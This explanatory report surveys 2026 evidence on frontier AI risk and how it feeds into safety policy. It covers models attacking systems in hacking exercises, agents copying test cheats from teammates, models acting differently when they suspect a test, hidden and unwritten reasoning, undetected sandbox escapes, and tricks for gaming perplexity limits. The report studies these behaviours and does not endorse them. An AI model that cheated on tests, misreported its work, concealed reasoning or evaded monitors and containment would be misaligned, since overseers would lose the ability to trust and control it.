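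|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

OpenAI's rate rose with each stronger model, while Anthropic's rose and then fell almost to zero, so greater ability doesn't have one fixed effect on conduct. The third column shows why the zeros for GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 aren't equally reassuring. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked impractical, so it might attack if the task were easier or its skills were better. Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it stated that its tools were returning made-up results. It might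 have acted differently if it had treated the results as real, but the attacks broke its instructions either way.

In June, Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 roughly comparable in conduct to Opus 4.8. The gap between 60% and 8% doesn't prove that judgment wrong, because Opus 4.8 was held back mainly by obstacles and often ran out of room to work. Two models that are similarly willing to break rules can do very different amounts of harm if one is better at hacking.

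A model's answers about what is right poorly predicted what it would do. In the replays, Järviniemi and colleagues gave Mythos 5 up to 16 pieces of information indicating that its target was a real person outside the exercise. When asked, it increasingly answered that an attack would do real harm, yet it kept attacking in every sample. Even with an explicit note not to attack, it continued in three of 25 samples.

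Incidents as serious as these seem to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training. The search found four cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems, and no others of similar or worse severity. All four occurred in hacking exercises that a configuration mistake had connected to the internet. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage had flagged, so the search could have missed cases that Claude wrongly considered harmless.

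### Cheating that spreads between agents

Companies increasingly run teams of agents that build on one another's work, so one agent's cheating can influence the rest. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six frontier models. Vaid preregistered the experiments, recording their design and predictions in advance. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, much like the doubling example, and a rule against writing code to fit particular tests. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test or report that the test was wrong.

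When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. Of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then changed one feature of the record at a time and kept the model's weights the same, so the experiments can show which features caused the cheating. One feature was the statement that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. With no example to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated when the record included this statement, compared with 4 of 68 when it didn't.

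An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Warnings worked much better if they came early. After an honest agent warned its team about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not labelled the earlier cheat, compared with 82% if the record had marked it as accepted.

A record containing a cheat suggests to an agent that cheating is allowed and shows it a method that works, which is useful when every correct solution fails. Agents copied the same code less often when it was marked as rejected, but many still did, so both the apparent permission and the method seem to matter.

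In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Cheating carried over to a new problem within the same conversation, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had seen a cheat accepted, and 32% if they had not. But it largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. All 3,055 agents followed the rule on the networks' second problem.

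These results are strong evidence that safety-testing an agent alone can miss how it behaves in a team. They are weaker evidence of how often teams cheat in ordinary use, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task had a faulty test, and about 80% of the agents ran on a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

The differences between models don't follow ability either. After one accepted cheat, the cheating rate rose from 9% to 86% for the old GPT-4.1, and from 17% to 58% for the newer GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the Opus 5.5 result may not apply to every Claude model.

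### How recognizing a test distorts the result

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. It weakens a safety test if the model behaves differently when it suspects one. Suppose a model breaks rules in 1% of tasks that it takes for tests and 10% of tasks that it takes for real work. If it recognizes a share a of the tests, the measured rate is

a × 1% + (1 − a) × 10%.

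A model that recognizes 20% of the tests breaks rules in 8.2% of all tests, and one that recognizes 90% breaks rules in 1.9%. The second appears more than four times as safe, but both break rules in 10% of real work. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests.

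AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A careful model might consider this possibility without believing it or behaving differently. But Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

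### Better conduct or better recognition?

Anthropic tested its own models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent may reach. Mythos 5 went beyond its permitted access in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also reports the lower tendency to escape. The newer Claude models also did far better than Mythos 5 in AISI's invented scenarios.

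How much of this reflects better conduct depends on how often the models recognized that they were being tested. Anthropic also examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during a separate set of automated audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested appeared to influence a specific choice in 43% of the transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

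If the 43% also applied to the sandbox scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 behaved perfectly in that 43%, then its 3.1% of violations all came from the other 57%. Its rate there would be 3.1 ÷ 0.57, or about 5.4%, which is still far below 39% and would imply a real improvement. But if its behaviour were affected in 96% of scenarios, its rate in the remaining 4% could be as high as 78%, which would be consistent with no improvement. Neither the 43% nor the 96% was measured in the sandbox test, and cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour.

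In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested whether models cheat less when told they are being tested. The experiment used a task with a tempting shortcut and added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but by Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. The result also bears on Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with different safeguards.

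Across a set of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. But a closer look showed that Fable 5.2 had sometimes given false accounts of its solutions and had exploited a flawed scoring rule in an ordinary task. The post concludes that the two models lie and exploit weak grading about equally often, and that Fable 5.2 is mainly better at avoiding traps it can recognize. The work took only a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it is the most direct evidence that recognizing traps explains part of the improvement.

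Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, compared agents' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose changed its success rate substantially, and telling it a false purpose changed the rate in the opposite direction. A model that mistakes a safety test for a hacking contest may break rules because it treats winning as the goal. The effect of stating a test's purpose could also explain the drop for Fable 5.2, since the added line hinted at what the test was measuring.

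Some of the improvement in the Claude models' behavior is probably real. Opus 5.5 reached almost the same sandbox rate as Mythos 5.2 with less sign that it knew it was being tested, and in AISI's scenarios the newer models mostly held back because an attack was out of scope or harmful. But Järviniemi and colleagues could not separate better conduct from better recognition of tests. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation in only 2% of its runs, and its successors did so much more often. The best way to measure the improvement is to compare behavior in tests with behavior in real use, as OpenAI did.

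### Why readable reasoning helps

A monitor, often another model, can read an agent's chain of thought and stop a harmful plan before the agent acts. In early 2026 a METR researcher tested Anthropic's monitoring software by playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But METR concluded that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming, which are the equivalent of a model's chain of thought.

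This protection depends on the model needing to write out its reasoning. A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, which limits how many steps it can do in a row. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as people need paper to multiply two ten-digit numbers. METR found that no company's most capable model at the time could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down.

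Written reasoning can still be incomplete or misleading. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their chains of thought, and when asked afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. In the replays of the July incident, models mentioned real-world harm in 11% to 57% of attacks, depending on the model. Mythos 5 often wrote poor arguments that its target was simulated, and a monitor that accepted them would have let the attack continue.

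Developers can also accidentally damage this source of evidence by penalizing bad reasoning. Vaid describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which training penalized any cheating that a monitor found in a model's reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention.

### Reasoning without written steps

A model that can work out more before it writes anything leaves less of its reasoning in the text for a monitor to check. AISI measured this ability with mathematics problems that models had to answer without writing out any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no earlier model in the test got past problems that would take about six minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings.

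A separate estimate from September 2026 was based on 37 sets of tasks, including science questions, puzzles and code. It put Astra's 50% time horizon without written reasoning at about 30 minutes, with a plausible range from eight minutes to an hour. For GPT-5.5, released in April, the figure was about three minutes. Astra's result was well above what the researchers had expected from the trend in earlier models.

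The 30-minute figure is a rough guess, because the usual curve fits Astra badly. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 sets, which left too few hard tasks to show where it starts to fail. A direct fit to the short-answer tasks gave 2.5 hours, with almost no upper limit. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting two to 96 hours and assumed Astra would score zero on all of them. This lowered the estimate to about 19 to 32 minutes, depending on the tasks and the method. Critics replied that Astra might well solve some two-hour tasks, and that the data support only a figure above roughly eight minutes.

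Astra's ability to reason without written steps is also very uneven. It solved 78% of the chess puzzles this way but only 31% of the sudokus. Its 80% horizon was a minute or two, so it can't reliably do half an hour's thinking without writing out the steps.

Even so, a person can plan in a few minutes how to make a harmful action look innocent. With written reasoning and tools, Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a week, so most of the work on a long project still has to be done in text. The danger is that Astra may work out the short, decisive part of a plan without writing it down.

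AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their written reasoning. Newer models were better at this, although they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following explicit instructions, the test measured how well they can hide their reasoning, not how often they do so in ordinary use.

If reasoning becomes less readable, monitors will have to rely more on what agents do. AISI tested this kind of monitoring by asking models to try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to make an attempt in 64% of its runs, so at most about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape.

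This doesn't contradict the 3.1% in Anthropic's sandbox test, because AISI measured whether the model could escape unnoticed when asked to, while Anthropic measured how often it exceeded its access without being asked. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

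## How capability gains enter safety policy

Most rules for frontier AI take effect when a model's capability, or the computing power used to train it, reaches a set level. Capability is easier to measure than the chance of harm, and for the worst harms, a rule that takes effect only after the first case comes too late. But a capability measure can miss the skill that makes a model dangerous, and a rule based on it can require costly safeguards for a model that poses no threat.

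### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues cites the gold-level olympiad results of 2025 in both its first Key Update (October 2025) and its second full edition (February 2026). Its assessment of danger relies on other evidence, such as tests of hacking and biological knowledge. The Australian Department of Industry notes that the report makes no specific policy recommendations.

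In the February edition, Bengio and colleagues give warnings that have held up much better than the figures. They describe AI's abilities as uneven, with failures on some simple tasks, and say that tests before release don't reliably predict how a model will behave in use.

According to the February edition, agents could reliably complete coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, had an 80% time horizon of 66 minutes on METR's tasks. By September, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about 40 hours. METR's usual curve suggests that its 80% horizon is a fifth of that, or about eight hours, which would be 16 times the report's figure. The olympiad score of 35 was superseded nine months after the Key Update.

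A yearly report can't avoid publishing figures that go out of date. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a figure that is six months old at publication is already too low by a factor of about three, and a year after publication it is too low by a factor of 32. The growth rate would be more useful to policymakers than the latest value.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

Governments that act early may impose measures that turn out to be useless or harmful, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma.

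Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year and would halve the chance of an attack that does $10 billion of damage. The safeguard is worth the money if the chance of an attack is above 0.4% a year. At 1%, it prevents $50 million of expected harm a year, but at 0.1% it prevents only $5 million. A year-long study might show whether the chance is above or below 0.4%, but the danger would remain while the study ran.

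Nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe to within a factor of ten, because such forecasts get almost no feedback. A partial solution is to decide in advance which test results will trigger which safeguards. People still have to guess where to set the thresholds, but they can debate them before a company has a finished model to sell.

### The argument from capability to risk

The claim that stronger models bring greater risk rests on four premises, each of which needs its own kind of evidence:

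1. Skill in mathematics and coding carries over to harmful tasks. Tests of those tasks, and trials that compare people with and without AI, bear on this. So far the support is strong for hacking and weak for laboratory biology.
2. As agents improve, people let them do more without supervision. The evidence has to come from records of ordinary use.
3. Stronger models are harder to test. Comparisons of a model's conduct in tests and in real use can show this.
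4. Capabilities improve faster than safeguards. This requires dated measurements of both.

Evidence is mixed on how closely people supervise AI agents. In a passage quoted on the site Ftrain, Anthropic compared METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 with how long Claude Code worked before handing back to its user. About 99.9% of these turns were shorter than 42 minutes. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but users interrupted the model and answered its questions far more than one would expect from a test. By August 2026, OpenAI's agents were running for about three workdays for every workday of human labour, which left people little time to watch each step.

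Progress in capabilities is easier to document than progress in safeguards, because no index tracks safeguards in a comparable way. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in its capabilities index to April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October. The best evidence that safeguards lag behind capabilities is that developers have had to stop work to let safeguards catch up.

Some of the premises could hold even if others were false. A criminal who uses a model to find security flaws supervises it willingly, so misuse could grow even if every agent behaved perfectly and every test were reliable. A model that is poor at biology could still do damage by breaking rules on a company's network.

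### Objections and replies

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that harm depends on how people deploy AI, and that deployment advances far more slowly than benchmark scores. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they had to reorganize their work. On this view, a model with a high score endangers nobody until someone connects it to something important, and people are cautious about doing so where mistakes could do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most defences outside the model. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, but an email filter can check where the message came from.

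This is a strong objection to forecasts of sudden change across the economy. It is weaker for hacking, because an attacker doesn't need to reorganize a factory or get a regulator's approval. It is weakest for harm inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an incident that occurred before any release, during the company's own hacking tests, in which models with reduced safeguards got past the controls that isolated them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models that nobody had told them to target. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the containment failure supports their emphasis on what a model can reach.

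Restricting capable models can also do harm. In the same document, OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", in which AI gives people who protect computers a temporary advantage. If they can't use the best models, flaws stay unrepaired until attackers find them. Restrictions can also delay scientific and medical work, which is a harm even though nobody can name the people who would have benefited. OpenAI sells these models, so it has an interest in arguing against restrictions, but the discovery of HAWK's weakness before anyone relied on it is a good example of how access helps defenders. Staged access, in which trusted defenders get a model's strongest features first, keeps part of that benefit, but only while attackers lack an equally good model.

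A third criticism, that contest scores are a poor basis for safety rules, is largely correct. In NIST's tests, mathematics scores correlated only weakly with hacking scores, and models can now achieve gold-level olympiad results at low cost. A rule that applied to every model with such a score would cover many that pose little danger. The better rules avoid this by testing models directly on the harmful task.

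### Thresholds in companies' safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's published plan for what it will do when its models reach certain dangerous capabilities. OpenAI distinguishes High capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier, from Critical capability, which could open new ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before the release of a High model. Critical models also need them during development, whether or not the company plans to release them.

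Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for four situations:

- models that help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons
- models that replace the rare experts needed to design new ones
- models with enough access and autonomy to sabotage safety work
- models that automate research

A model passes the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Progress at twice the old rate also meets the threshold if automated research is a plausible cause and the trend points to further acceleration. Twice the rate means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies effective computing by 9, a year at the doubled rate multiplies it by 9², or 81.

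METR's October estimate for Anthropic was 1.9 times the earlier rate, which in this example would multiply effective computing by 9^1.9, or about 65. The estimate is just under the threshold, but its 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 extends well to either side of it. A company could choose a defensible analysis that gave 1.9 if it wanted to avoid the stricter duties, or another that gave 2.1 if it wanted to be cautious. A precise threshold is of limited use when the measurement is this uncertain, unless the policy also settles who measures and what happens in doubtful cases.

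Anthropic has also weakened its commitments for models that pass a threshold. Under an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy such a model only with the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry recommendations if other developers do not. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

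Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises that people had based important decisions on. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, is more favourable. It supports the new public risk reports and favours honesty about constraints over commitments that a company won't keep. But it notes that the reports still rely largely on Anthropic's own account, and warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse. Anthropic's reasoning about competition is plausible, though the company acknowledges in the policy that the situation it describes has not yet arisen.

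### How GPT-6 Astra triggered new safeguards

OpenAI's handling of Astra in the summer of 2026 is the clearest case of a measured capability leading to new safeguards. Under the company's framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

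| Date in 2026 | Finding | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out Critical capability | Stricter isolation and monitoring; a pause for Astra work that falls short |
| 18 August | Same assessment, plus the Hugging Face incident | Two-week pause in some training already taken; largest planned run on hold |
| 1 September | Astra meets the threshold | Strongest hacking features only for a small group of testers |
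| 3 September | No change | Release with stronger protections |

*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a response that OpenAI began before it had firm evidence, based on a few days of preliminary tests and expert judgment. The company treated "cannot rule out" as enough reason to act, which is a reasonable way to deal with the evidence dilemma when a pause is easy to reverse and the theft or escape of a model is not.

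OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. The system uses roughly a fifth as much computing as the work it monitors. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to stop the work. An attack that takes less than an hour could therefore be over before anyone intervenes.

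Later tests supported the early warning, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model was the first to meet the threshold. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that, in expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system and built working attacks on them. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI would restrict the model's most powerful hacking features. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released the model broadly two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

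The case also exposes gaps in the framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had pointed out that the framework did not yet specify how to respond to a Critical model, so OpenAI had to work out much of the response in August. One new safeguard was a set of monitors that read Astra's chain of thought, but InfoQ also reports that this reasoning had become substantially harder to monitor. In September OpenAI paused its most capable models again after an agent escaped a training sandbox, so containment was evidently still incomplete.

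Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, calling for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, like those required in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admits it can't yet match those industries' rigour.

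### Computing thresholds and government action

Laws usually set the threshold for regulation by the number of arithmetic operations that training requires, because a developer can calculate it beforehand. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53 requires developers of models above 10²⁶ operations to report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with yearly revenue over $500 million must also publish a safety framework.

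A common estimate for a standard model is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which is above the European threshold of 10²⁵ and below the Californian one. The weakness of these thresholds is that they measure training computation rather than capability. The olympiad model SU-01 has 30 billion parameters, and a model of that size would need about 56 trillion training tokens to reach the European threshold. A developer could therefore probably match SU-01's gold-level score without triggering the European presumption, although the European Commission can designate smaller models on other grounds.

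The United States has relied on a less formal arrangement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes an executive order of June 2026 that called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

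Lawfare's analysis describes the result as licensing in practice. Such a system can respond to a new danger faster than a statute can, but developers can't tell in advance which test result would block a release, and outsiders can't tell whether the government applies the same standard to every company. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

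### The proposal to limit perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different measure, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For each token in the text, the model gives a probability to the token that actually comes next. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

and

perplexity = e^loss.

Suppose a model gives the next four tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The loss is about 1.04 and the perplexity about 2.83, so on average the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, but real text is never fully predictable. Prediction is connected to ability because some text can be predicted only by doing the work, as when a model has to multiply to predict what follows "17 times 24 is".

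*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that pre-training produces a model's underlying intelligence and that most other methods only harness it. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a stated milestone. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, extends this to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and passing each one would require proof of adequate safeguards.

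Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's proposal does not yet set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or provide a penalty. It is still a marked change for the company. In 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued that trying to stop superintelligence would be risky and difficult, and might require something like global surveillance.

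Perplexity has one clear advantage over counting operations, because it also reflects gains in efficiency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who doubts that it is exactly the right measure but thinks it is much better than computing power alone. OpenAI's own data show why this matters. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast.

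GPT-6 Astra landed almost exactly on Epoch AI's existing trend for capabilities, with no jump comparable to the sevenfold change in loss. Either the new pre-training gains have yet to show up fully in tested skills, or a given drop in loss now improves capabilities less than it used to.

### Objections to a perplexity limit

In reply, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, because it leaves out much of what makes a model capable, companies could easily game it, and a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

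GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. A limit on loss alone would have treated the two models the same. If those scores are on Epoch AI's scale, the gap equals about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate. Much of the gap came from reinforcement learning.

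In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under a cap that held perplexity fixed. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores still rose about half as fast as the best scores overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the result applies to closed models, such a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, from 14 points a year to about seven. Progress would probably slow less than that, since companies would move staff and chips to whatever the cap did not cover. That shift could also make models less safe if it led to more reinforcement learning, which can reward cheating.

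A limit on pre-training perplexity is easy to game because a company under it would want its perplexity to look high. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Subtler tricks would also work. If a model gives 999 tokens a probability of 1/2 and one token a probability of 10⁻³⁰⁰, that single token raises its perplexity from 2 to about 4. An auditor would notice this at once from the separate probabilities, but not from the average alone.

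Honest differences between companies' models also make perplexity hard to compare. *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, a set of technical notes, warns that the measure depends on the model's vocabulary. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1/4. One treats the word as a single token and has a perplexity of 4. The other splits it into two tokens with probabilities of 1/2 each and has a perplexity of 2. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference if everyone used the same text.

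Lower perplexity does not always mean more correct answers, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves. On a test with two possible answers to each question, a model that always gives the right answer a probability of 60% makes no mistakes and has a perplexity of 1.67. A second model gives the right answer a probability of 99% on 95 out of 100 questions and 40% on the other five. It makes five mistakes, but its perplexity is about 1.06 because it is so confident on the rest. A limit based on perplexity would therefore restrict the less accurate model first.

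Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, though less than other ways to slow development. They worry most that researchers would keep finding better training methods during the pause. Someone could steal those unused methods, or a company could apply them all at once when the limit rose and quickly recover much of the delayed progress. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on pre-training methods too, and have an outside body judge compliance, because otherwise the least honest developer would gain most from the agreement.

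### A legal ban

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would replace voluntary limits with a prohibition. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law.

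OpenAI's plan would have developers agree on a limit, which they could raise as their safeguards improved. The bill would instead have Congress set a prohibition, which a company could not escape by declining to sign an agreement or by switching from pre-training to reinforcement learning. But the bill's definitions have to be right. If the listed traits already describe models in ordinary use, as Reason's title asserts, the law would ban useful products along with dangerous ones. If the definitions are too narrow, developers could build around them. An American law would also do little about open-weight models from China, which are only months behind.

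In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. Kaplan shares part of that aim, arguing that such improvement must not happen without human oversight. But Claude already led about a quarter of Anthropic's research work in August, under human supervision, so a ban would have to define how much AI help to allow and how closely people must supervise it.
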